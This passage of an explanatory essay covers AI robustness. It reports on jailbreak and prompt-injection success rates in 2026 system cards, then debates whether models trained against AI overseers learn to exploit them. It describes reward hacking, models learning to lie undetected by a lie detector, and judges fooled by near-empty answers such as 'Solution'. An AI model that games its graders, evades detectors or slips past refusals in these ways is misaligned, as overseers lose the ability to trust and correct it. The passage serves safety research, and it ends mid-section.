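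Training on known attacks failed here much as it had with KataGo. Nasr and colleagues argue, based on earlier work on images, that training gives meaningful protection only if it keeps generating new attacks against the current model. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, which may be why those defenses held up better, but they still protected mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

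### Attack success rates in 2026

Newer models resist many attacks much better, but attack success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

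The figures for repeated attempts are partly encouraging. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, eight attempts would succeed 79 percent of the time. Attackers needed up to 200 attempts to reach that rate, so the model must have been much harder to fool in some cases than in others, and in about a fifth of cases it resisted every attempt. KataGo had no comparable set of cases in which it was safe from the cyclic adversary, which could steer almost any game towards a ring.

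Later Claude models did better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive injection attacks in coding succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero, probably because the test was easier then. It is therefore risky to infer a trend from headline rates in successive reports, and safer to compare models within a single report.

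The evidence that language models become harder to exploit as they improve is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection clearly better than Sonnet 4.6. Its Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. But Anthropic described Mythos 5's overall resistance to attacks on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, a less capable model. At least in that comparison, the substantially more capable model was little more robust overall.

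TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when injected instructions came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. This is a serious limitation because agents spend much of their time reading outside content.

Progress has been faster on jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, almost a fivefold reduction in one generation. OpenAI's system card for Astra adds that the improvement extends to longer sessions. However, these are the developer's own tests, and a determined attacker would adapt to the new model.

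Outside experts have continued to find weaknesses when they had time and good access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers. According to OpenAI, the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in its products and classifiers. An ordinary attacker would not have had this help, but one team found these vulnerabilities in only a few months.

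### The model and the filters around it

Attacks on a language model can become less successful because the model is better or because filters block requests before the model answers them. Anthropic's recent releases make these causes easier to separate. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so any difference between the two in resisting misuse must come from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released that November.

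When Fable 5's filters detect a risky query, they send it to a less capable fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The newer model may be harder to jailbreak, but the filters would send most attacks to the fallback however robust the newer model was. Either way, the arrangement limits the damage, because a successful attacker gets help from a weaker model.

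SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. This is the company's own assessment, but it shows why a screenshot of a harmful-looking answer is weak evidence about a particular model.

In the February tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the number of cases in which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts by a little over a quarter, so most of the vulnerability remained. Safety instructions can also help. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where it receives such instructions, than when developers used it without them. OpenAI improved its filters for GPT-5.6 and then put more effort into the model's own refusals for Astra, so the rise from 59 to 91.5 percent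 probably comes mostly from the model itself.

Protection of either kind can make a system less useful. FAR.AI's essay called this a "robustness tax". Its example was a 2022 image classifier, provably protected against small alterations, that was only as accurate on ordinary pictures as unprotected classifiers had been four years earlier. According to paddo, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

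*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Anthropic, reports that the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evaded these filters almost every time, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers.

The quality of the answers matters because complicated jailbreaks used to make models less competent. In the team's tests of 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, performance fell by an average of 33.1 percent for the small model Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length. A successful attack on a better model is therefore more useful to the attacker, because the model can do more to begin with and keeps more of its ability. If attacks succeed a fifth as often but each success can do ten times as much harm, the expected harm from the same number of attempts doubles, so robustness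 has to improve quickly just to keep the total risk constant.

### Gleave's 2024 prediction

By July 2024, three attempts to defend Go programs had failed. That month, Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT" in the near term.

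This has held up for more than two years, if patching means removing the problem. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's researchers reported in May 2026 that a known jailbreak could get past deployed classifiers. Both companies had spent heavily on defense and had much more capable models than in 2024.

The prediction is a worse guide to how much progress was possible. Other software also has flaws that nobody has removed. Gleave said in the earlier interview that a secret vulnerability in a phone's operating system costs about a million dollars. Many people could afford that, but the market is small because it is hard to make money from the vulnerability. By this reasoning, an imperfect defense can succeed if it makes attacks cost more than they earn. The best coding results from 2026 may be moving in that direction, but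 an attack that succeeds against an agent more than half the time within 200 attempts is still very cheap.

FAR.AI's essay also gives a reason not to extend the prediction indefinitely: a long series of broken defenses doesn't prove that a good one is impossible. Cryptographers kept breaking one another's ciphers for decades, and a standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows. Language models are a harder case, though, because a cipher has a precise definition of security, while people disagree about which answers are harmful.

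Go was a good guide to what happens when developers train chatbots on known attacks. In both Go and chatbots, defenses that stopped every known attack failed against new ones, and greater general ability didn't fix this. Gleave's argument from Go to chatbots was weaker in treating the network as the only thing a developer could improve. The company running a chatbot can also filter requests, pass them to a weaker model, or apply stricter rules to suspicious accounts.

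A long automated search found the ring attack on Go AIs, but people have often found attacks on language models that automated searches missed. A developer who tests a new language model only with automated attacks is therefore likely to overestimate its robustness.

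## The argument that AI systems will exploit their AI overseers

Jailbreaks and injected instructions come from people who want to misuse an AI system or interfere with it. An exploit can also arise during training, even if nobody intends an attack. Developers often train one AI system to get high scores from another. If the scoring system has weaknesses, training may teach the first system to exploit them. FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a few months after the first attacks on KataGo.

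The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a language model into a helpful chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model instead of people because it can score millions of answers quickly and cheaply.

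### The steps of the argument

FAR.AI calls the system that will eventually act in the world the main system, and any AI system that helps to train or check it a helper. A helper that scores or supervises the main system is an overseer. The argument has four steps:

1. Many methods for aligning an AI system, which means getting it to do what its developers intend, use a helper to train or check it.
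2. The helper will have exploitable weaknesses, as other machine learning systems do.
3. If the helper's scores guide the training, the training strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits a weakness.
4. Training will therefore tend to find exploits, and the main system will learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

The claim that developers will rely on helpers has held up well. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plans for AI systems that match or exceed highly skilled people. They expect systems to become harder to supervise as their abilities outgrow their overseers', so they plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems rather than rely purely on people. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also chose AI-assisted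 oversight as its first approach to training honest systems.

The claim that AI overseers are exploitable rests on a long record of successful attacks on machine learning systems. In 2023 FAR.AI knew of no system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and attacks on KataGo had just shown that even a superhuman system could be vulnerable. This record is good evidence that an overseer will have weaknesses, but weaker evidence that an AI will find them during training, since the people who attacked KataGo were deliberately looking for a flaw.

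However, finding a flaw doesn't require intelligence or intent. Many algorithms for attacking neural networks are much simpler than the networks they fool. In training, gradient descent alone may find the flaw, because it repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to raise its score. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. Training on each batch of answers makes the phrase slightly more common in the next, until nearly every answer contains it.

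Whether this happens also depends on how hard the task is. A language model that can already summarize an email well may get a high score just by doing so. The adversary in Go could not succeed this way, because winning without an exploit would have required playing better than a superhuman program. Exploits should therefore be a bigger problem for tasks near or beyond the limit of what the main system can do.

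### Two training objectives compared

The attack on KataGo and the training of a chatbot have very similar objectives:

Go adversary: choose α to maximize P(α beats v)

language model: choose π to maximize E[r(x, y)]

Here α is the adversary's policy and v is the fixed victim. For the language model, π is its policy, x is a request, y is its answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over many requests and answers. Neither objective includes a term for what people would normally want, which is good Go from the adversary and good answers from the language model. Both kinds of training work by trial and error and need only the target's outputs.

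The differences are also important.

| | Adversary against KataGo | Language model trained on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Stays frozen | Developers can update it during training |
| Starting point | Random weights | A model that already imitates human writing |
| Honest way to succeed | Play better Go than a superhuman program | Give better answers |
| Measure of success | A win under exact rules | A score that may be wrong |
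| Limit on how far the policy can change | None | Usually a penalty for moving away from the starting model |

Most of these differences make an exploit less likely in the language model's case, but it may be harder to detect. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, the failure is obvious, whereas a rising reward looks the same whether the answers have improved or have only become better at fooling the reward model.

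A main system and its overseer conflict only where the overseer is wrong, so FAR.AI went too far in describing their relationship as inherently adversarial. A reward model that judges correctly gives its highest scores to the best answers, and training against it improves the main system. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), FAR.AI restated its view in terms of a "student" model and a "teacher" model, and expected the student, in most circumstances, to follow the letter of the teacher's feedback rather than its spirit.

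### How the risk varies by method

In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively rated several alignment methods by the main system's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. The ability depends on how much computation is available for developing an exploit and how much information the main system has about the helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal.

| Method | How it works | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
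|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | The system learns to produce outputs that a learned model of human judgment scores highly | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The system learns to copy examples of human behavior | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
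| Imitative iterated amplification | Copies of an imitator work together on a question, a new model learns to imitate the group, and the process repeats | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | A tool looks for flaws in the system but gives it no training signal | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which made the better case. Such methods can help a person avoid being fooled, but they don't protect against an argument that fools both the person and the AI system assisting them.

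Imitation is safer because the system isn't rewarded for a helper's approval. The closest thing to an exploit is memorizing the examples, which is fairly harmless. But an imitator rarely gets much better than the people it copies.

One commenter on the essay warned of another danger, that an imitator acting in the world could install cameras or make people more predictable so that it could copy them more accurately later. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, replied that training on recorded examples would discourage this, because the people in the recordings didn't install cameras. The behavior could arise if the system were rewarded for matching people's choices in real time. Even then, the strategy would be hard to discover by trial and error, though a system that understood its own situation might find it.

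Iterated amplification gives copies of a model an incentive to avoid asking one another questions that would produce bad answers. But a model may have a lot of information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can cause errors in all the work that depends on it. FAR.AI compared this method with KataGo's training, in which the network learns to imitate its own search. The ring flaw survived that training, so repeated amplification doesn't reliably remove a deep flaw in the original model.

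An auditing tool gives the main system no direct reward for passing, but there is usually still some selection for systems that pass. A developer who has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to abandon it after one failed audit, and may alter it and audit it again. If an audit misses a certain flaw 5 percent of the time, and the developer audits 20 altered versions that all have it, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A main system that had long-term goals and knew it would be tested might also behave well just to pass the test, though it would have to do so without practice.

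The danger is greater if developers train the system to pass its overseer's checks. FAR.AI cited a 2017 result by Papernot and colleagues, who found that training image classifiers on slightly altered pictures could stop the usual attacks without making the classifiers robust, since pictures altered to fool a different network still fooled them. Shah and colleagues warn that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

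### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the argument in online discussions of FAR.AI's work. He agreed that AI systems lack robustness and that this has consequences, but denied that it causes serious problems for reinforcement learning from human feedback as long as people keep supplying feedback during training.

Suppose the reward model overrates confident nonsense, and the language model learns to produce it. When people see these answers, they mark them down, the reward model learns from their corrections, and the nonsense stops earning high scores. The language model may find another exploit, but people can correct that one in the same way.

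The reward model only has to judge correctly the kinds of answers that the language model is currently producing, so it never has to become robust to every possible input. Each batch of feedback makes a little more training safe. The final reward model can still have thousands of weaknesses, because the product is the language model. On this view, poor robustness is just poor sample efficiency, which means needing more human feedback to reach the same result.

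Greenblatt also had reasons to think the extra cost would be manageable. Larger models seemed to need less feedback. The main system doesn't have to be clever to exploit the reward model, so exploits should appear early, while they are still harmless. Companies would also have a strong commercial reason to fix them, because a chatbot that produces nonsense is a bad product.

Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method published shortly after the essay, trains the language model itself to favor the answers people preferred. Greenblatt thought this should eliminate the problem for ordinary human feedback.

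The objection assumes that the AI system can't fool the people giving feedback. Greenblatt acknowledged this, but regarded it as a separate problem from the robustness of AI overseers. He thought similar reasoning applied to debate and other forms of scalable oversight.

### Gleave's reply

Gleave accepted much of this and agreed that, for ordinary human feedback, the problem amounts to sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, the language model would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He thought the method would probably work with enough human data and some tuning.

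But he thought that the amount of feedback could be enormous. It might grow roughly in proportion to the difficulty of the task, or exponentially. Suppose exploits of a reward model vary like the ring positions in the earlier example, which have ten features with three possible values each, and people need 1,000 comparisons to correct one mistake. The reward model needs 30,000 comparisons if it can learn about each of the 30 values separately, but about 59 million if it has to be trained on every combination. Gleave pointed out that if people had to give that much feedback, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the main system directly.

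He also doubted that current methods would keep working. Human feedback mostly brings out abilities that a language model has already acquired by imitating text. Training a model to far surpass people at a task could require much more reinforcement learning, and exploits might appear faster than people could correct them. Greenblatt questioned whether so much more reinforcement learning would be needed. A model that predicts human writing extremely well may have to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out its existing abilities might be enough to reach superhuman performance.

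Gleave's strongest point is about work that people can't judge. If a system proposes a chip design that no engineer can understand, nobody can mark the design down for exploiting the reward model, so the correction that Greenblatt relies on doesn't happen.

Gleave suggested a possible answer on Greenblatt's behalf. An overseer could learn to imitate a person who admits when they don't know, and scalable oversight could then break the uncertain cases into parts that people can judge. The overseer would need to detect that an input is unusual, but not to judge it correctly. Detection is probably easier than full robustness, but KataGo's confidence just before it lost its stones shows that detection can fail.

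The two also disagreed about whether temporary exploits leave lasting damage. If training rewards deception for a while, later corrections might remove the deceptive behavior or only make it harder to detect. Gleave at first said such side effects were his central concern. Greenblatt thought they would be mostly harmless, and Gleave later wrote that he could see it going either way.

Greenblatt's argument seems stronger than Gleave's when competent people can check a fair sample of the work, and FAR.AI's conclusion that many alignment methods will fail is too broad for those cases. But developers most need AI overseers when people can't check the work, and in those cases Gleave's argument is stronger. Debate doesn't clearly make the objection hold there, because it helps only if every important exploit leads to some step that a person can recognize as wrong.

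### What evidence would decide between them

Researchers would learn most from measuring how much human feedback is needed to keep a reward model accurate as the main system becomes more capable and trains for longer. Slow growth in that amount would support Greenblatt's view, and exponential growth would support Gleave's. Researchers would also need to measure whether correcting one exploit protects against similar ones. KataGo did badly on this when its adversary switched to larger rings. Somewhat more encouragingly, Howe and colleagues found that larger language models coped better with small changes in an attack.

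Even measuring a reward model's robustness is difficult. Developers test its accuracy on pairs of answers, so an attacker has to find a pair that it ranks wrongly. Text also can't be altered in tiny steps, as the brightness of a pixel can. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the only reliable measure so far is how long a language model trains against the reward model before reward hacking appears, meaning that the language model raises its score without doing the intended task.

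*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* proposes a more direct test. Researchers choose a task for which they have a trusted overseer, then train a model to get low scores from that overseer and high scores from the one they want to test. If the model succeeds, the tested overseer has an exploitable weakness. The method used against KataGo was similar, and in both cases a failed attack doesn't prove that the target is robust. Even when the attack works, it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same exploit.

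Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied ordinary training more directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity and used it to help label honest and deceptive answers. The labels usually ranked undetected lies above honest answers, and honest answers above detected lies. They then trained models on these labels. Some models became honest, while others learned to lie in ways that the detector missed.

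The model was more likely to be honest when the detector caught more lies and training kept the model closer to an honest starting point. It was also more likely to be honest when it learned from a fixed set of answers, as in direct preference optimization, than when it explored by writing its own. These results count against the claim that training against an exploitable overseer always produces exploitation. They also give some support to Greenblatt's suggestion about direct preference optimization, although developers often prefer methods with more exploration because those tend to produce better models. But the experiment did not include repeated human correction, so it does not settle the main dispute.

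A further experiment could test whether exploiting an overseer does lasting damage to a model. Researchers could let a model exploit its overseer, then correct the overseer and continue training. They could also use the corrected overseer to train a copy of the model saved before the exploit, and compare the two. If the two models behaved alike even in hidden tests, Greenblatt's view that temporary exploits are mostly harmless would look much stronger.

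### Training that tolerates faulty overseers

One remedy is to make overseers more robust, for example by training reward models on answers that fooled earlier versions. FAR.AI supported this work but expected only modest progress, since many capable researchers had already spent about a decade on adversarial robustness. It preferred fault-tolerant alignment, its term for methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are exploitable. It compared this approach to computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit the harm a compromised program can do.

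The simplest precaution is to isolate the main system from helpers that aren't needed for its training. If the main system can't query an auditing tool, and the tool's results never affect its training, it can't practice against the tool.

Developers can also use several different helpers, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. Gleave stressed in a September 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, that the helpers need to fail independently, for the same reason that copies of one reviewer are poor at checking one another.

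The attacker also must not learn which check failed. Gleave compared this with guessing a PIN. A 12-digit PIN has a trillion possibilities, but someone told after each guess which digits are wrong can find it in ten guesses or fewer. This is a serious problem for overseers that provide a training signal, because a combined score that rises a little whenever one helper is fooled reveals much the same information as feedback on which digit is right.

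FAR.AI's other proposal was to rewind the main system. Developers would train it for a while, collect human feedback on the results and use it to update the overseer. They would then return the main system to its earlier state and train it again with the updated overseer. An exploit could fool the overseer once, as long as it didn't work again after the update, and the final system would not inherit behavior learned in the discarded run. This would cost more than ordinary training, and Gleave suggested that the extra cost could measure how much harm poor robustness does.

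### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers can also limit how strongly training optimizes for a high score. For example, they can have the starting model write N answers and use the one the reward model scores highest. If the starting model writes a certain exploit once in a million answers, the chance that the exploit appears among 100 answers is at most 1 in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. The protection weakens as N grows, and a large N takes too much computation.

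A more common method subtracts a penalty when the new model's answers become very different from the starting model's. Cundy and Gleave give the standard objective, which for each request x is to maximize the average of

reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

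KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all answers y

The penalty is large when the new model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. Suppose ordinary answers earn a reward of 1, while an exploit earns 3 but the starting model uses it only one time in a million. A model that always used the exploit would gain 2 points of reward and have a KL of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The table shows the result for three values of β. The last column uses the known solution to this objective, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward/β).

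| β | Penalty for always using the exploit | How often the best policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 99.8% |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a rare exploit into nearly the only answer the model gives. A developer who weakens the penalty gradually could therefore rarely see the exploit until it dominates the model's answers.

The penalty applies equally to exploits and real improvements. A brilliant answer that the starting model would write once in a million attempts is penalized as much as an equally unlikely exploit. Strong penalties therefore protect a model best when developers want one close to what they already have. They also preserve any faults in the starting model, and Cundy and Gleave started from a model that its developer had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong penalties are practical for the most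 advanced systems, because developers have trained reasoning models with smaller and smaller values of β.

### FAR.AI's forecast and Gleave's later views

In the essay's March 2023 forecast, FAR.AI gave researchers a 20 percent chance of solving robustness before transformative AI, which implied an 80 percent chance that overseers would still be vulnerable when developers trained the first transformative system. FAR.AI thought a later solution was most likely, at 45 percent, because vulnerable AI systems would by then support much of the economy, so robustness research would attract far more money, and AI could do some of the work. It gave a 35 percent chance that researchers would never solve robustness, because attacks might keep improving as fast as defenses.

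These were subjective guesses, and Gleave has since become more optimistic about some parts of the problem. In the September 2025 interview, he said careful engineering could probably make scalable oversight work up to human-level AI and perhaps a little beyond. Past that point he was unsure, because people could no longer give reliable feedback on many tasks. He also worried that companies would rush out fixes that taught a system to hide its faults. *From Discovery to Deployment* reports that scalable oversight became a major focus of FAR.AI's research in 2025.

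Gleave reported a larger change of view in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. After a decade of skepticism about solving adversarial robustness, he said defenders now seemed to have the advantage on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. To give such help, a model has to understand the request and go along with it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

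That reason applies only partly to AI overseers. A language model in training may need to find just one kind of answer that the reward model overrates, and it gets a very large number of attempts. The interview is therefore not a retraction of the 2023 argument.

Gleave also put the existential risk from AI at about 10 percent over the next few decades, and thought careful engineering could reduce it to about 1 percent without a major research breakthrough. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2023 forecast, which was about something different. But his optimism about engineering alone would be hard to sustain if safety depended on fully robust overseers that probably wouldn't arrive in time. His later view makes more sense if imperfect overseers can often be good enough, and that position is much closer to Greenblatt's than the essay's was.

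## What optimization does to reward models and AI judges

Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed mainly about how far a language model can train against an imperfect grader before its answers get worse, and how much human feedback it takes to prevent that. Measuring this with people is expensive because they would have to judge many answers at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model instead.

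### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

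They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the researchers measured the distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R(d) is the average gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The constant α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The researchers fitted both constants to the data, separately for each method. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty, which has the same symbol.) For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

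KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Using the proxy to pick the best of 24 million answers would yield no more true reward than taking the first answer, even though the proxy score would be higher than with any smaller sample.

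Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward peaked later and higher. In the example, halving β would double the peak reward to 2 and move the peak to d = 4. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

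A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system automatically exploits its grader more, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warned that these models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

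Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selection. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring answer usually owes some of its score to the noise, just as the top student in an exam was usually a little lucky. With normally distributed noise, this effect slows the gains in true quality but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep favoring length far past the point where it helps. KataGo's failure with rings seems to be similar.

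### How much more feedback helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence allowed. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given request. When K is small, it limits the gain. When K is large, the amount of data does, and further optimization only risks making the answers worse. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM).

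They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew in line with the square root of ln M. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or the square root of M, though for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

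Because growth is this slow, large improvements require far more comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the gain by only about 41 percent. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. This seems to support Gleave's fear that the amount of feedback needed could grow exponentially.

There are two reasons for caution, though. First, the gains from even a perfect grader grow slowly when it only picks among a model's ordinary answers, because exceptionally good ones are rare. Second, the researchers collected all the comparisons from the starting model's answers, before optimizing anything. Greenblatt's argument relies on people correcting the model's current answers, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

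Greenblatt also expected direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, to eliminate the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is evidence against this. It used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that these methods followed the same curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the models' bias toward long answers did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

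### Deliberate attacks on reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes the experiment most like the attack on KataGo. The researchers froze a leading reward model and trained a small language model to write answers that the frozen model would score above average but a second reward model would score very low. Four people then compared these answers with ordinary ones, without knowing where each came from. An attack succeeded if the frozen model preferred the answer that people thought was worse.

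For comparison, the researchers trained another language model on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target | What it overrated | Success of deliberate attack | Success of ordinary training taken too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Answers that repeat the request | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
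| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

All three targets were among the best on a standard benchmark, so these results are strong evidence that capable graders have exploitable weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that training will find those weaknesses. In a similar test with a simulated gold model, the overtrained language model often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A longer training run might have found worse exploits, but the attacker had a large advantage because the second reward model showed it where to look for mistakes.

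### AI judges that accept empty answers

Ordinary training sometimes finds a severe exploit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one when a training run collapsed. They were training a language model to answer questions, and an AI judge compared each answer with a correct reference answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

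The team then tested ten such responses, including a colon and a single space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often various judges accepted them and how well each judge agreed with people on normal answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
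| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra training on empty answers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Go AIs show the same gap between average and worst-case performance. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4 percent of the empty answers on average, but 57.7 percent when the answer to a mathematics problem was a blank space. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good judgment with fairly low error rates, and the larger ones were fooled more easily.

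For the extra training, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. Most of the improvement, however, came from ordinary training as a judge, which had already lowered the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent.

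A fixed list of ten phrases is also a weak test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search for short strings to which a judge assigns high probability at that point in the text, and which a model in training could plausibly write. The strings fooled judges more than 90 percent of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54 to 72 percent for the original ten. All these judges are old, and newer ones may well reject a blank space, but searching for new strings would test them better than reusing the old phrases.

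### A judge that reasons, and a model that learned to refuse

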